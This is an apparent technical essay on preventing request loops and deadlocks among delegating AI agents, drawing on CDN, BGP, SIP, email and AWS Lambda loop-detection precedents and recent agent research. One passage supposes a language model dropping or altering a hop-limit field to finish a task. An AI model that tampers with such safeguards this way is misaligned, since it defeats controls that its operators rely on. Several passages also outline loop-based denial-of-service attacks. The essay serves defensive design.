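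The rule against removal binds only the companies that adopt the standard. If a CDN lets its customers delete the header, attackers can still use it, even against CDNs that follow every rule. Any client can also write false entries, so a CDN that refuses requests because of the header must ensure that attackers can't exploit the refusals. The standard permits signatures but doesn't define them.

Little public evidence shows how widely CDNs have adopted the header. Some companies made other changes soon after the 2016 study. CDN77 promised to stop overwriting Via, Cloudflare began to build a check that used Via, and Alibaba chose monitoring and rate limits. In *Preventing Malicious Request Loops*, Cloudflare's public response to the study, Sullivan blamed the problem on services that depart from web standards.

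Support from engineers at three large CDNs suggests that the 2019 CDN-Loop standard had a good start, but it doesn't show how widely the standard is used. GetPageSpeed, a software vendor, sells an Nginx module that treats the CDN-Loop header as a counter and blocks a request when the count gets too high. A useful survey would need to identify which CDNs still let customers delete the header, since one such CDN is enough to complete an attack.

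The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce routes to one another, has had a shared path record for much longer. Each announcement carries an "AS path", which lists the number of each network it has passed through. A network that finds its own number in the list normally rejects the route. Registries assign the numbers, so two networks shouldn't have the same one. The list travels with the announcement rather than with the packets, so BGP can prevent a loop before anyone sends traffic along it. But BGP doesn't check the default rules inside customers' routers, which cause many of the loops that Koch and colleagues found.

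### What a search for one's own name requires

These systems differ in their details, but a relay that searches for its own name depends on the same few conditions in all of them:

- The relay has a name that stays the same while the request is in circulation, and no other relay uses that name.
- It writes the name into every request that it sends on.
- The other relays pass the entry along unchanged.

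If these conditions hold, a relay can stop a loop the first time the request returns. The circle between A, B and C ends after three hops, even if the companies want to allow legitimate chains of 20. A hop limit that allowed those chains would let the loop run for 20 hops.

Only one relay in a loop has to check the path record to detect the loop. If A adds its name to each request it forwards and searches for that name in each request it receives, B and C only have to leave the entry in place. But A's check fails if either of them deletes the entry, as MaxCDN's servers did with other companies' headers.

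The check also works only if a request returns to a name already on the list. A chain that reaches a new name at every hop can continue forever without triggering it. This is unlikely among mail servers, since administrators set them up one by one and give them lasting names. But software can create an agent with a new name in the middle of a task.

### Agents that are copied, renamed or created for one task

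A company may run many copies of one agent to handle its traffic. Suppose the travel company runs 20 copies of A, each with its own name, and only A checks for loops. If C's request reaches a different copy each time, all 20 can handle it before any name repeats. If the system picks copies at random, the first repeat comes at about the sixth visit on average. A simple remedy is to give all the copies one name, as CDN-Loop does for all the servers of a CDN.

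But a name can also cover too much. If a bank used one name for all its agents, its loan agent might refuse a request that had started with its personal banking agent and gone through a credit agency, even though the loan agent was seeing the request for the first time and there was no loop. The mail operator who needed to allow 12 lines from a single system had a similar problem. Most companies would probably do better with one name for each service, shared by all its copies, than with a name for each copy or one for the whole company.

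Renaming should cause less trouble, because few delegation chains are likely to last long enough for a company to rename an agent while its request is circulating. An agent may have several names at once, for instance if a partner offers it under another brand, but its operator can search the list for all of them. The IETF's email revision similarly requires a server choosing where to send a message next to search the list of possible destinations for any name or address by which others might know it.

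Agents created for one task are a more serious problem. Suppose A's company starts a temporary agent for each request and gives it a random name. When C's request arrives, the company starts another agent. The new agent finds only unfamiliar names in the list, so it asks B to rebook, and the loop repeats.

The list in this example gets longer without repeating any of A's names. A temporary agent could avoid this by using the name of the permanent service that created it. A limit on the length of the list would also work, since it doesn't depend on the names.

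A2A gives agents a reasonable basis for stable names, because each agent card contains a web address and the domain name system prevents two companies from holding the same domain. The conditions on writing and preserving entries are harder to meet, because A2A doesn't require agents to create a path record or pass one on. A language model may also leave out a record that is part of the text it reads when it rewrites or summarises the task. Ordinary software outside the model's control should therefore add and copy the entries.

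Companies may also have commercial reasons to delete entries. The airline that runs B might not want A to learn which payments company it uses. Existing path records raise similar concerns. Received lines can reveal the names of machines inside a private network, and Ludin and colleagues warn that CDN-Loop can expose details of how a CDN works.

However, only the relay that wrote an entry needs to understand it. B could write a code that looks random to everyone else and recognise it if the request came back. A and C would still learn that another relay had been involved, but the code wouldn't identify that relay.

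Chen and colleagues built something similar for Nginx. Their version encrypts a keyword and a random number, then uses the result as a header's name. An attacker who doesn't know the name can't write a rule to delete the header, but the CDN can decrypt the name and recognise it. The method fails if another relay forwards only approved headers. An agent platform that drops metadata it doesn't recognise would defeat a coded path record in the same way.

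Even if the record is complete and accurate, A can't tell from the names alone which request to refuse. The list is A, B, C whether C sends back the whole rebooking task or only asks about the voucher.

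## Telling a harmful loop from a useful return

To decide which requests to refuse, A has to compare C's request with the one it handled earlier. SIP proxies have a similar problem, because a call can legitimately pass through the same proxy twice. The SIP standards contain an exact test for telling such a return from a loop, which works because a proxy's decisions are simple. Because an agent's decisions are more complex, A would need a different test.

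### Four ways a circle can behave

SIP engineers distinguish loops from spirals, and computer scientists distinguish deadlock from livelock. All four can occur between A, B and C:

- A loop is the return of a request to a relay with nothing changed that would make the relay act differently. C sends A "rebook this traveller's cancelled flight", and A knows only what it knew when it asked B, so it asks B again.
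- A spiral is a return to the same relay with something relevant changed, so that handling the request again is legitimate. C asks A whether the traveller has accepted a voucher, and A looks up the answer.
- A deadlock is a circle of agents each waiting for the next to answer. C asks A something that A can't answer until it hears from B. B is waiting for C, so nothing moves.
- A livelock is continued activity that makes no progress towards finishing the task. B quotes a fare difference of 140 euros, C asks A to confirm the amount, and A asks B whether the price still holds. By then it is 145 euros, so B asks C to approve the new amount, and so on.

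"Loop" and "spiral" describe a single return, while "deadlock" and "livelock" describe the whole circle, so the terms overlap. Agents that keep handling a loop are in a livelock. The changing fare also produces a livelock, but each return is a spiral, because A receives a new amount every time and has good reason to check it. A test applied to one return at a time would let this circle continue until the hop limit ran out.

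### The SIP test

Every SIP request carries a record of its path in Via entries. Each proxy adds an entry with its own address and a branch value, a code that identifies this copy of the request. Sparks and colleagues corrected the loop test as part of their defence against attacks that use loops to multiply requests. They recommend a two-part branch value. The first part is unique to each copy, and the second is a fingerprint of everything that affects where the proxy sends the request.

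Proxies commonly use a hash as the fingerprint. A hash is a short number computed from longer data, so that the same data always gives the same number and different data almost never gives matching numbers. The hash must cover at least the address the request is going to, any Route headers the proxy used (which list proxies the request has to visit), and any other fields the proxy's lookup uses.

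The test then works as follows:

1. When a request arrives, the proxy searches the Via entries for its own address.
2. If it finds an entry with a fingerprint, it computes the hash again from the request as it now stands.
3. If the new hash equals the old one, the request has looped. The proxy rejects it with error 482, "Loop Detected".
4. If the new hash differs from all the old ones, the request is spiralling, and the proxy continues to process it.

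Suppose a proxy in Leeds receives a call for anna@leeds.example. Anna has asked it to ring both her mobile and her account in York. The proxy hashes the address, gets 7c21, and writes that into its Via entry. A forgotten rule in York sends Anna's calls back to anna@leeds.example. When the request returns, the Leeds proxy hashes the same address, gets 7c21 again, and rejects the request. Anna's mobile keeps ringing because the copy of the request sent there did not loop.

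Now suppose the York rule sends Anna's calls to her colleague, ben@leeds.example. The request returns to Leeds with a different address, which gives the hash e05f. The proxy lets it through and Ben's phone rings. A proxy that checked only for its own name would have rejected this call.

The test takes little computation. Even if a request crosses 70 proxies and all of them run the test, they inspect at most 2,485 Via entries in total. A proxy is required to check for loops only when it sends a request to more than one destination. Sparks and colleagues considered Max-Forwards sufficient for requests sent to a single destination.

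Equal hashes are good evidence of a loop because a proxy's decision depends on a few fields, and the same fields normally lead to the same decision. But if the hash covers only the request, Anna might change her diversion before the request returns, and the proxy would then reject a request it could have delivered. Calls usually return too quickly for this to matter, but a delegated task may come back after an hour, when the agent knows much more.

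### What could an agent hash?

An agent's next step depends on the wording of the request, the agent's instructions, memory and tool results, and usually some randomness in the language model. A will block useful returns if its hash covers too little of this, and will miss loops if the hash covers so much that hardly any two requests match.

However, A has a lot of freedom in what it includes in the hash. Only A has to understand the hash, as with a coded entry in a path record, so it could cover private records that A would never show to B or C.

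Comparing exact text works well inside a single program, where a stuck agent often repeats itself word for word. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software hashes the name and arguments of every tool call and keeps the last 20 hashes. The developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. It catches such loops within three repetitions.

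Agents that delegate to each other write requests in their own words, so exact matches are probably much rarer. In *SemanticALLI* (2026), a study of reusing stored answers, none of 500 prompts exactly matched a stored one, but 194 were similar enough in meaning to count as matches. The prompts weren't returning tasks, so the figures are only a rough guide. But if A wrote "rebook the traveller" and C wrote "find the traveller another flight", a text hash would miss the loop.

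Exact matching also blocks useful repeats. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks that require many tool calls. Of the calls that repeated an earlier one, 29.9 per cent returned new information, often because the agent had changed something in the meantime.

The researchers then trained the model to avoid pointless repeats, and the share of repeats that returned new information rose to 69.8 per cent. This suggests that a ban on identical requests becomes less useful as agents improve, because a larger share of the remaining repeats have a purpose.

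Some loop detectors count a repeated call as a loop only if its result is also the same. This is more accurate than comparing calls alone, but the agent must do the work again before it can compare the results. For example, agent A would have to ask agent B to rebook a trip a second time, which might reserve a second seat. B's second answer would probably also be worded differently, so the comparison could miss the loop.

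**Structured fields.** The companies could agree on a few fields for every request, such as the type of task and the booking reference, and A could hash only those. Rewording a request would then not change its hash, but loop detection would depend on which fields they chose. If they leave out the voucher, a request that comes back after the traveller has refused the voucher looks like a loop. If they include the fare, the livelock over the changing price looks like a series of new tasks.

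The 29.9 per cent error applies here too, because a tool call already consists of structured fields. Fields also don't help much when B turns a rebooking into "approve a fare difference of 140 euros", since the two requests may share only a booking reference.

**Similarity of meaning.** An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can treat two texts as the same task if the similarity of their lists is above a threshold.

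In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested cycle detection on a stock-market assistant with a supervisor agent and two agents under it. They distinguished productive cycles, in which repeated calls make progress, from bad cycles, in which they don't. Of 1,575 runs, 57 contained a bad cycle.

Embedding similarity found 52 of the 57 but raised 267 false alarms. Many of these came from share-price data, which looked alike even for different companies. Two rebookings for different travellers might also look alike to A. A search for repeated sequences of calls found 88 per cent of the bad cycles, and 30 per cent of its alarms were correct.

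The best method raised an alarm only if both tests agreed. It found 86 per cent of the bad cycles, and 62 per cent of its alarms were correct, or about 49 cycles found and 30 false alarms. The thresholds were the best ones for this set of runs, so the method might do worse on a new application. It also used a complete record of what all three agents did, which A wouldn't have for B and C.

A better threshold may not solve the problem. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines software that reuses a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. It points out that an added constraint can change the correct answer but barely change the embedding. "Rebook the traveller, who has refused the voucher" may be closer to A's original request than "find another flight for this customer" is. Any threshold low enough to catch the reworded loop would then also block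 the request with the new fact.

Thresholds also don't carry over between embedding models. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), a similarity of 0.55 was a sensible threshold for one model. With another, random pairs of questions had an average similarity between 0.69 and 0.76, so the same threshold would have matched almost everything. Companies would need to use the same model to share a threshold. A could avoid this requirement by making all the comparisons itself.

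A could also ask a language model to judge whether a return is useful or part of a harmful loop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "step loop" as a group of steps that repeats an action or intent without advancing the task, and lets a language model decide whether one has occurred. A judge could take new facts into account, but each check would require another model run, and the judge could still make mistakes.

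A could hash its task fields together with its own record of the state of the case, such as whether the traveller has refused the voucher and which payments C has approved. This hash comes closest to the SIP test, because it covers the facts that should change A's decision. A shared record could also include facts known only to B or C, but the companies would have to agree to maintain it.

The table applies these tests to three requests that C might send to A. A should stop the first and handle the other two.

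| What A compares | Same task, reworded, nothing new | Same words, but the traveller has since refused the voucher | Question about the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Misses the loop | Blocks a useful return | Handles it |
| Task type and booking reference | Stops it | Blocks a useful return | Handles it |
| Similarity of meaning | Usually stops it | Blocks a useful return | Depends on the threshold |
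| Task fields and A's own record | Stops it | Handles it | Handles it |

The last option looks best here, but only if A's developers choose the right facts to record. If the record contains the current fare or the time of the last message, it will change on every visit and A will never detect a loop. I would be wary of relying on it without a hop limit.

Rejecting a request may not stop an agent from sending it again. Chen, Singh and colleagues tried software that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. The agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent without the software. C might likewise resend its request after A refuses it.

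### How often agents repeat themselves

George and colleagues' figures imply that 3.6 per cent of runs contained a bad cycle. This rate is the most relevant to delegation because their system had several agents, though all belonged to one application. George and colleagues also note that an earlier classification of failures in multi-agent systems lists "step repetition" as one of 14 types.

Single agents can repeat themselves often. In Chen, Singh and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B made at least one pointless repeat in 29.0 per cent of tasks when it could see its full history, and in 57.3 per cent when software replaced older parts of the history with a summary. These rates aren't comparable with the 3.6 per cent, because a single repeated call was enough for a task to count.

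Lost records seem to explain much of the increase. At 300 points where the agent was about to act, the researchers removed its most recent call and result from the history. The agent then repeated the call 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent when the record was present. But over whole tasks, between 52.0 and 62.7 per cent of runs still contained a loop even when the summaries included an explicit list or trace of past actions.

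There is good reason to let ordinary software compare the hashes. A may have summarised its conversation with B by the time C's request arrives, and even if the original request is still in A's history, A's language model may ignore it.

Repetition is a poor guide to whether a run will fail. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) rebuilt George and colleagues' detectors and tested them on 660 runs of a customer-service agent. They found repeated calls or repeated transitions between tools in 27.2 per cent of failed runs, but also in 14.1 per cent of successful ones.

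The detectors scored between 0.57 and 0.67 at separating failures from successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most of the failures, the agent gave up early, so this wasn't a direct test of finding loops. Still, a company that stopped every run with a repeated step would stop some that were going well.

### When every agent is waiting

In request-and-reply delegation, a circle of requests can cause a deadlock in two ways. A may need B's result to answer C, or A may handle only one request at a time. In the second case, C's question about the voucher waits in A's queue while A waits for B, even though A could answer it from its own records. A's developers can fix this by letting A handle several requests at once, but that doesn't help when A needs B's result to answer C.

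A hop limit doesn't detect either kind of deadlock because it stops falling when the request stops moving. A path record is more useful because software in front of A's queue could find A's name in C's request and warn that A may be waiting for itself.

A path record can't reveal a deadlock between separate tasks. Suppose A and B each handle one request at a time. A is working for one traveller and asks B for help, while B is working for another traveller and asks A. Each now waits for the other, but no name appears twice in either path record.

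Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas (2025), in *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection*, note that deadlocks arise more easily when people maintain and change services independently. They are also hard to diagnose, because a user may see only some of the services involved, and services outside the original circle can get stuck waiting for those in it.

Timeouts are the simplest remedy. A waits for a fixed time, then gives up on B and returns an error or tries something else. A doesn't need anyone's cooperation, but it can't tell a deadlocked agent from a slow one. If a legitimate task may take an hour, A has to wait more than an hour before it can safely give up. Rowicki and colleagues also warn that timeouts can make a deadlock look like a temporary performance problem, so nobody fixes it.

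Probes can detect the circle itself. The computer scientists Chandy, Misra and Haas published a well-known method in 1983. In the travel example, it works as follows:

1. A has been waiting for B for some time, so it sends B a small message, a probe, labelled with A's name.
2. B is waiting for C, so it passes the probe to C. If B were not waiting for anyone, it would discard the probe.
3. C is waiting for A, so it passes the probe to A.
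4. A receives a probe with its own label and concludes that it is part of a circle of waiting agents.

A can then cancel its request to B or answer C with an error. It doesn't need to know which agents the probe passed through, so the method suits companies that want to keep their arrangements private. Probes follow waits instead of tasks, so they can also find the deadlock between the two travellers.

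Rowicki and colleagues developed a modern version in which a monitor beside each service watches its incoming and outgoing messages and exchanges probes with other monitors. They gave a computer-checked proof that, for services that handle one request at a time, the monitors find every deadlock and raise no false alarms. The proof doesn't cover an agent that works on several tasks at once or keeps working while it waits. A returning probe also doesn't prove that B is stuck if B has asked three agents and needs only one answer.

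If one company runs all the agents, a central program can look for the circle directly. *SyncPlan* (2026) does this for agents that carry out a shared plan. It draws a graph of which agent is waiting for which, searches it for circles, and has a coordinator make a new plan if it finds one. *Keeping CALM* (2019) explains why this is harder in a distributed system. Each machine has only part of the graph, so machines must exchange information to find circles that span more than one of them. Companies might be reluctant to reveal whom their agents are waiting for.

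Language models don't reliably avoid deadlock by themselves. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested five models on the dining philosophers problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If every agent picks up the fork on its left, they deadlock, each waiting for a second fork.

When the agents acted at the same time, between 25 and 90 per cent of episodes ended in deadlock, depending on the model. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13 per cent. The worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no deadlocks in 20 episodes once alternate agents were instructed to start with opposite forks. These models are no longer the most capable, and competing for forks differs from waiting for replies, but the result suggests a simple rule can matter more than the choice of model.

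A similar rule for delegation would rank the agents and forbid any agent from asking one above it. Travel agents could ask airlines, and airlines could ask payment companies. This would prevent circles of waiting agents, but it would also stop C from ever asking A about the voucher.

### Requiring each delegation to shrink the task

Another approach is to make sure agents do some of the work themselves. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe Lossless Context Management, a system that manages memory and delegation for a coding agent. They were concerned that a sub-agent (an agent started by another to do part of its work) might hand its entire task to a new sub-agent, which would do the same, so that the work never gets done.

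Their scope-reduction rule requires a sub-agent to state two things before it starts another:

- The delegated scope, which is the specific part of the work it wants to hand over.
- The retained work, which is what it will still do itself.

If the sub-agent can't say what part of the work it will do itself, the software rejects the delegation and tells it to do the work directly. The rule doesn't apply to the main agent, which has no parent, to agents that can only read and explore, which can't start sub-agents, or to an agent that is dividing its work into independent tasks that run in parallel.

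Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each nested delegation must reduce the agent's responsibility, so the chain has to end even without a depth limit. They contrast this with Recursive Language Models, an earlier system with a fixed depth limit. A fixed limit can block a legitimate task that needs one more level, while their rule allows as many levels as the work requires.

The argument resembles the proof for hop limits, but it is weaker because a task doesn't shrink in whole numbers. A task can get slightly smaller at every step for a very long time, for example if each agent keeps only "check the final result" and delegates everything else. The rule also depends on a language model's description of its own plans, and a model can nearly always generate some description.

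The exception for parallel work leaves another gap. One of the system's tools can start many sub-agents at once, and these can use the same tool to start more. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this hasn't caused endless recursion in their use, probably because each level handles a smaller unit of work. The rule itself doesn't prevent such recursion.

The evidence for the rule is also thin. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation, which used one coding agent and a benchmark for reasoning over long texts, but it may have been rare on these tasks even without the rule. A fixed depth limit needs less evidence, because software can count levels without judging what the agents intend. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unbounded loops in agent code, similarly stresses that every path that can repeat needs an effective bound.

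The two methods would work well together, because the scope-reduction rule could stop an agent after one hop if it passes on its whole task, and a depth limit would stop chains that the rule misses. Between companies, the rule would also need someone to check each declaration, since no single program manages A, B and C.

Even honest declarations wouldn't always prevent a circle. A might keep the job of informing the traveller, B of issuing the ticket and C of making the payment. If C then asked A to arrange the new flight, every agent would have retained some work, but A would again have the task it started with.

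## When each relay writes a new request

Hop limits, path records and hashes are useful only if they reach the next relay. A router forwards the packet it received with a few header fields changed, so the time-to-live field goes with it by default. An agent usually sends a regenerated request, which is a new request prompted by the one it received. If agent A sends a request to B and B then writes to C, nothing from A's message reaches C unless B, or the software around B, includes it.

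The biggest obstacle to using network remedies for agents may be that each relay writes a new request. Telephone systems, email and cloud services also have relays that respond to one message by writing another, and all three have had loops that their hop limits could not stop.

### Devices that end one call and start another

A SIP proxy forwards a call request. Other devices answer the incoming call themselves, place a second call to the person the caller wanted, and connect the two. In SIP, such a device is called a back-to-back user agent (B2BUA), the term used in *A Taxonomy of Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2013). It joins a server, which receives requests, to a client, which sends them.

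Under the original SIP rules, a back-to-back user agent (B2BUA) ended the incoming request at its server half and started a new one from its client half. It could therefore set Max-Forwards to 70 on the new request and leave out the Via entries, which proxies need to detect loops. If a misconfiguration sent the call in a loop, the count went back to 70 each time the call passed through the B2BUA.

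The IETF's standard on loop detection for these devices reports that endless loops had happened "numerous times" and had caused outages. A configuration mistake usually started the loop, which then continued indefinitely because B2BUAs reset the hop count, as they were allowed to do.

Vendors had tried other ways to detect the loops. Some devices counted the unfinished requests between the same two addresses. Others looked for their own media address, which is where the other side sends the sound, or hid an identifier in a field that they expected other devices to leave unchanged.

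The IETF considers all of these methods brittle. Legitimate calls can split into several copies or return to the same device, so it is hard to set a limit on repeats. Another B2BUA in the loop can also interfere with whatever the method relies on. Agent developers might well try similar methods, such as counting open tasks for one booking or putting a code in the text of a request. B could drop the code by summarising the request before asking C.

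### The 2014 rule for B2BUAs

The IETF published its remedy in August 2014, twelve years after the SIP standard. A B2BUA must now follow the same Max-Forwards rules as a proxy, so it copies the lowered value into any new request it generates from an incoming one.

The rules apply to requests that set up a call and to requests outside any call. They are optional for requests within an existing call. Some devices set the hop limits for those requests based on the number of relays they saw earlier, and copying the limits could cause problems for these devices.

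The standard requires the hop limit but not the path record, since it only recommends the Via loop test. One likely reason is privacy, because companies often use B2BUAs to hide details of their networks, and a hop count reveals much less than a list of relays.

Some operators' B2BUAs reset Max-Forwards to hide how many hops a request had already made. The IETF says that hiding this count conflicts with loop detection, and it lets administrators decide which matters more. B2BUAs must follow the rules by default, but manufacturers may include a setting that overrides them. If one operator in a loop uses that setting, the loop can become endless for every operator in it.

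Agents could avoid some of this conflict by subtracting a random amount between one and three from the hop limit. If B did this, C couldn't tell exactly how many agents had handled the task. A loop would still end, because the proof that a hop limit works only requires each relay to lower the number by *at least* one. However, some legitimate chains would run out of hops sooner.

### Two relays that hide the past

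Sparks and colleagues had warned in 2008 that a request can lose its history between networks. A call can leave a SIP network through a gateway, cross the ordinary telephone network, and enter a SIP network again through another gateway. If the conversion loses the request's history, the call looks new when it returns, and neither Max-Forwards nor the loop test can protect against a loop.

They saw the same danger in B2BUAs. A developer under pressure to hide information might delete the data that other relays use to find loops, and promise that the device will detect loops itself. This can work if only one relay in the loop does it, but if two do, neither can detect the loop.

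In the travel example, suppose B deletes the path record it receives and writes only its own name. C and A keep that name, so B finds it when the request returns. But if C also replaces the record with its own name, C deletes B's name, B deletes the names of A and C, and none of the three ever finds its own name in the list. A company that deletes path records can't rely on its own check, because it doesn't know whether another company in the circle also deletes them.

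Agents may cross gateways more often than phone calls do. Rosenberg and Jennings describe agents that contact people by email, voice or chat. For someone at another company, the agent may have only an email address or a phone number. Suppose C emails the travel company's support address to ask about the voucher, and A answers that mailbox for the company. The task has returned to A, but any hop limit in C's A2A data is lost unless software copied it into the email.

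### How far an agent resembles a B2BUA

Rosenberg, who also led the work on the SIP standard, and Jennings make the comparison in their July 2026 draft, which lists several ways one agent can bring in another. In "passthrough", the first agent stays in the middle and relays messages between the user and the second agent without acting on them. They note that SIP engineers could consider this a B2BUA.

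The comparison covers only passthrough, but the draft also describes a "sidebar", which is closer to delegation. In a sidebar, the first agent privately asks a second one for information. For example, a user asks a travel agent for popular beach destinations in spring. The agent passes the question to a travel blog's agent, adds that it concerns people living in New York, and asks for a structured answer.

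B's request to C resembles a sidebar. A B2BUA turns one SIP request into another, so the hop limit has a fixed place in both requests. An agent in a sidebar also changes the content, and a language model selects what to include. If the hop limit were part of the text, the model could drop it, just as it could drop a path record, or change it to finish a task.

The draft, which is meant to prompt work on standards, calls for a way to send metadata, such as a booking code or a notice that a task is complete, between agents without showing it to the user. A hop limit could be sent the same way, although the draft doesn't discuss loops.

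### Automatic replies

Two programs can also form a loop by replying to each other. Suppose Anna emails Ben just before she goes on holiday, and both have switched on automatic replies. Ben's program replies that he is away. Anna's program answers with its own notice, which triggers another from Ben's. Each notice is a new message with new Received lines, so the number of lines a mail server counts doesn't grow as the loop continues.

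Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, sets out several rules against this:

- An automatic reply should carry a header field called Auto-Submitted with the value "auto-replied". Programs should not send automatic replies to messages in which this field has any value other than "no".
- A program that sends absence notices should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days. The recommended default is seven days.
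- A program must not reply to a message with an empty return address. Automatic replies may use an empty return address themselves, so that other programs have nowhere to send an answer.
- An automatic reply should generally have only one recipient. This reduces the risk of "sorcerer's apprentice mode", a fault in which one message triggers several others and each of those triggers the fault again.

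The rules need different amounts of cooperation. The Auto-Submitted label stops the loop only if Ben's program reads it. The seven-day rule limits the loop even if his program answers everything, because Anna's program sends him one notice and then nothing for a week.

A could use a similar memory. Its software could refuse to ask B for a second rebooking of the same flight within an hour. This would work even if the task came back by email with no trace of its history. It would also block a useful second attempt, for example if the airline cancelled the new flight too, so the traveller or an employee would need a way to override it.

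The label is harder to use for agents because it acts like a hop limit of one. A person's message can trigger an automatic reply, but that reply can't trigger another. Nearly all messages between agents are automatic, so the same rule would stop most delegation after the first agent.

Moore allows for automatic services that ask for replies to go to another automatic service. These services must prevent loops, but the standard doesn't specify how. An agent that works by email can be one of these services, and a count would suit it better than a label that only shows whether a message is automatic.

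The Auto-Submitted field could include a hop count. The standard lets consenting parties add experimental parameters whose names begin with "x-", so C's email could carry `auto-generated; x-hops=4`. Mail programs that follow the standard may ignore the parameter but must still recognise the `auto-generated` label. An ordinary holiday responder would therefore not reply, while A's software could use the count to determine whether to continue.

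### Servers that answer each other's errors

A similar fault affects some of the Internet's basic services. *Loopy Hell(ow)* (Pan, Ascheman and Rossow, 2024) studied servers that answer one error message with another. If two such servers start exchanging errors, they can continue forever. An attacker can start this loop by sending one server a single packet with the other server's address forged as the sender.

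The time-to-live (TTL) doesn't help because every reply is a new packet with a new TTL. Each packet reaches its destination normally, and the destination then sends another. The routers between the two servers forward these packets as ordinary traffic.

With millions of servers, the researchers couldn't test every pair. They looked for possible loops as follows:

1. They sent each server up to about 30 handmade messages, mostly errors or invalid requests that it should have ignored.
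2. They grouped the replies by meaning and sent samples from each group back to all the servers. This showed which kind of reply each server gave to each kind of message.
3. They searched the results for circles. If one server answers message type X with type Y, and another answers Y with X, the two can form a loop.
4. They put their own machine between sample pairs and relayed the messages slowly. If more than 25 packets passed between the two servers, they counted the loop as real and stopped it.

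An estimated 296,000 servers were vulnerable, which gave attackers billions of possible pairs. The study covered DNS, which looks up Internet addresses, NTP, which sets clocks, TFTP, which transfers files, and six older protocols. In the final test, 95.2 per cent of the sampled NTP pairs formed a loop, as did 84.5 per cent of the TFTP pairs and 70.1 per cent of the DNS pairs. Some of the other pairs failed only because a server was no longer reachable.

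These figures count servers that could loop, but the researchers had not found them looping. In *Loop DoS*, an announcement from the researchers' institute, CISPA, Rossow said that as far as they knew, nobody had yet carried out the attack in the field.

The standards for DNS, NTP and TFTP already advised servers not to reply to errors, but many programs did. In all nine kinds of TFTP loop, servers answered errors with more errors. Some of the NTP loops probably came from old software with a bug that had been public since 2009. A rule for agents could likewise take many years to reach every agent, so it would help if agents that follow the rule could protect themselves from those that don't.

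Programs can also form a loop without recognising each other's errors. Pan and colleagues set up a DNS server and a TFTP server on their own machines and sent a TFTP error to the DNS server. The DNS server read the message as a badly formed DNS packet and returned a DNS error. The TFTP server couldn't parse that error, so it sent another TFTP error, and the loop continued. Pan and colleagues recommend that servers not reply to malformed messages. Rate limits may only slow a loop down, and an attacker can restart one that has stopped.

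Agents could be more prone to such loops, because a language model can write a plausible reply to almost any text. Suppose C's email about the voucher reaches a ticket system, which replies that it has opened ticket 4471. C replies with thanks, which opens ticket 4472. Neither program has made an error or delegated anything, but the exchange could continue indefinitely.

Silence would be a good response to the ticket notice, but agents sometimes need a reply. If A sends B a request that B can't understand and B doesn't respond, A may wait until it times out. B should return an error for the task, and A's software should record the task as failed without treating the error as a new request. A2A makes this fairly easy because each response belongs to a known task. In an email inbox, software has to work out which messages are requests and which are replies.

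### Loop detection in AWS Lambda

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a system that carries a count across new messages. Its Lambda service runs a customer's program, called a function, when a certain event occurs. For example, a function might start when an order arrives in a queue, process the order, and write the result to a second queue.

Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, in *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, describe a loop that starts if a wrong setting makes the function write its result to the first queue instead. Each result starts the function again, which writes another message to the same queue, and the customer pays for every run.

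Lambda detects the loop with a count in a tracing header, which is separate from the order itself. In one example, the header includes `Lineage=43e12f0f:5`, where `43e12f0f` is a hash that identifies the function and `5` means that the same original event has started the function five times. When the function sends its result through AWS's software library, the count goes with it.

According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda blocks the next run after about 16 runs in one chain of requests. If another program called the function and is waiting for an answer, that program gets an error. For other events, Lambda can send the blocked event to a separate queue, where engineers can inspect it. The feature is free, on by default, and doesn't require customers to switch on tracing.

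Like a path record, the count identifies a function, but like a hop limit, it doesn't stop the event at the first return. Dave Crocker similarly suggested that mail servers should count only the Received lines naming their own domain. The count allows useful returns, but a limit of 16 would be expensive for agents. At the illustrative price of 10 cents a hop, 16 rounds between A, B and C would cost $4.80 and take 48 minutes.

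The library handles the header, so the customer's function doesn't have to understand or preserve it. The function can rewrite the order completely without affecting the count. An agent platform could handle the count in the same way for a language model that rewrites a task.

However, Lambda can't follow an event through every service:

- When the feature launched, it covered direct calls between functions, AWS's queue service SQS and its notification service SNS. AWS (2024) later added S3, which stores files, and the current documentation also lists custom event buses in EventBridge, which pass events between applications.
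- Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through another service, such as the DynamoDB database. Ngai and Murari, in *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs*, explain that every service in the loop must support detection.
- The function must use a recent enough version of the library.
- Customers can switch detection off for functions that are meant to call themselves.

AWS extended the feature to all its commercial regions on 31 August 2026 (AWS, 2026). AWS owns the services and writes the library, yet its coverage still has gaps, and it advises customers to set billing alarms as well. Companies that connect their agents would first have to agree on a shared format, and each would then have to add it to its own email, ticket and queue systems.

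### What agents would need

Like a path record, the count should be in a separate field outside the language model's control. The software around each agent could handle it in four steps:

1. When a request arrives, the software reads the hop limit before the model sees the text. It rejects the request if the limit is zero.
2. It stores the limit with the task.
3. When the model asks to contact another agent, the software finds the task that the model is working on, lowers its limit by one, and attaches the result to the new request. If the result would be zero, it refuses to send the request and tells the model to finish without help.
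4. When a response or error comes back, the software links it to the existing task instead of starting a new one with a fresh limit.

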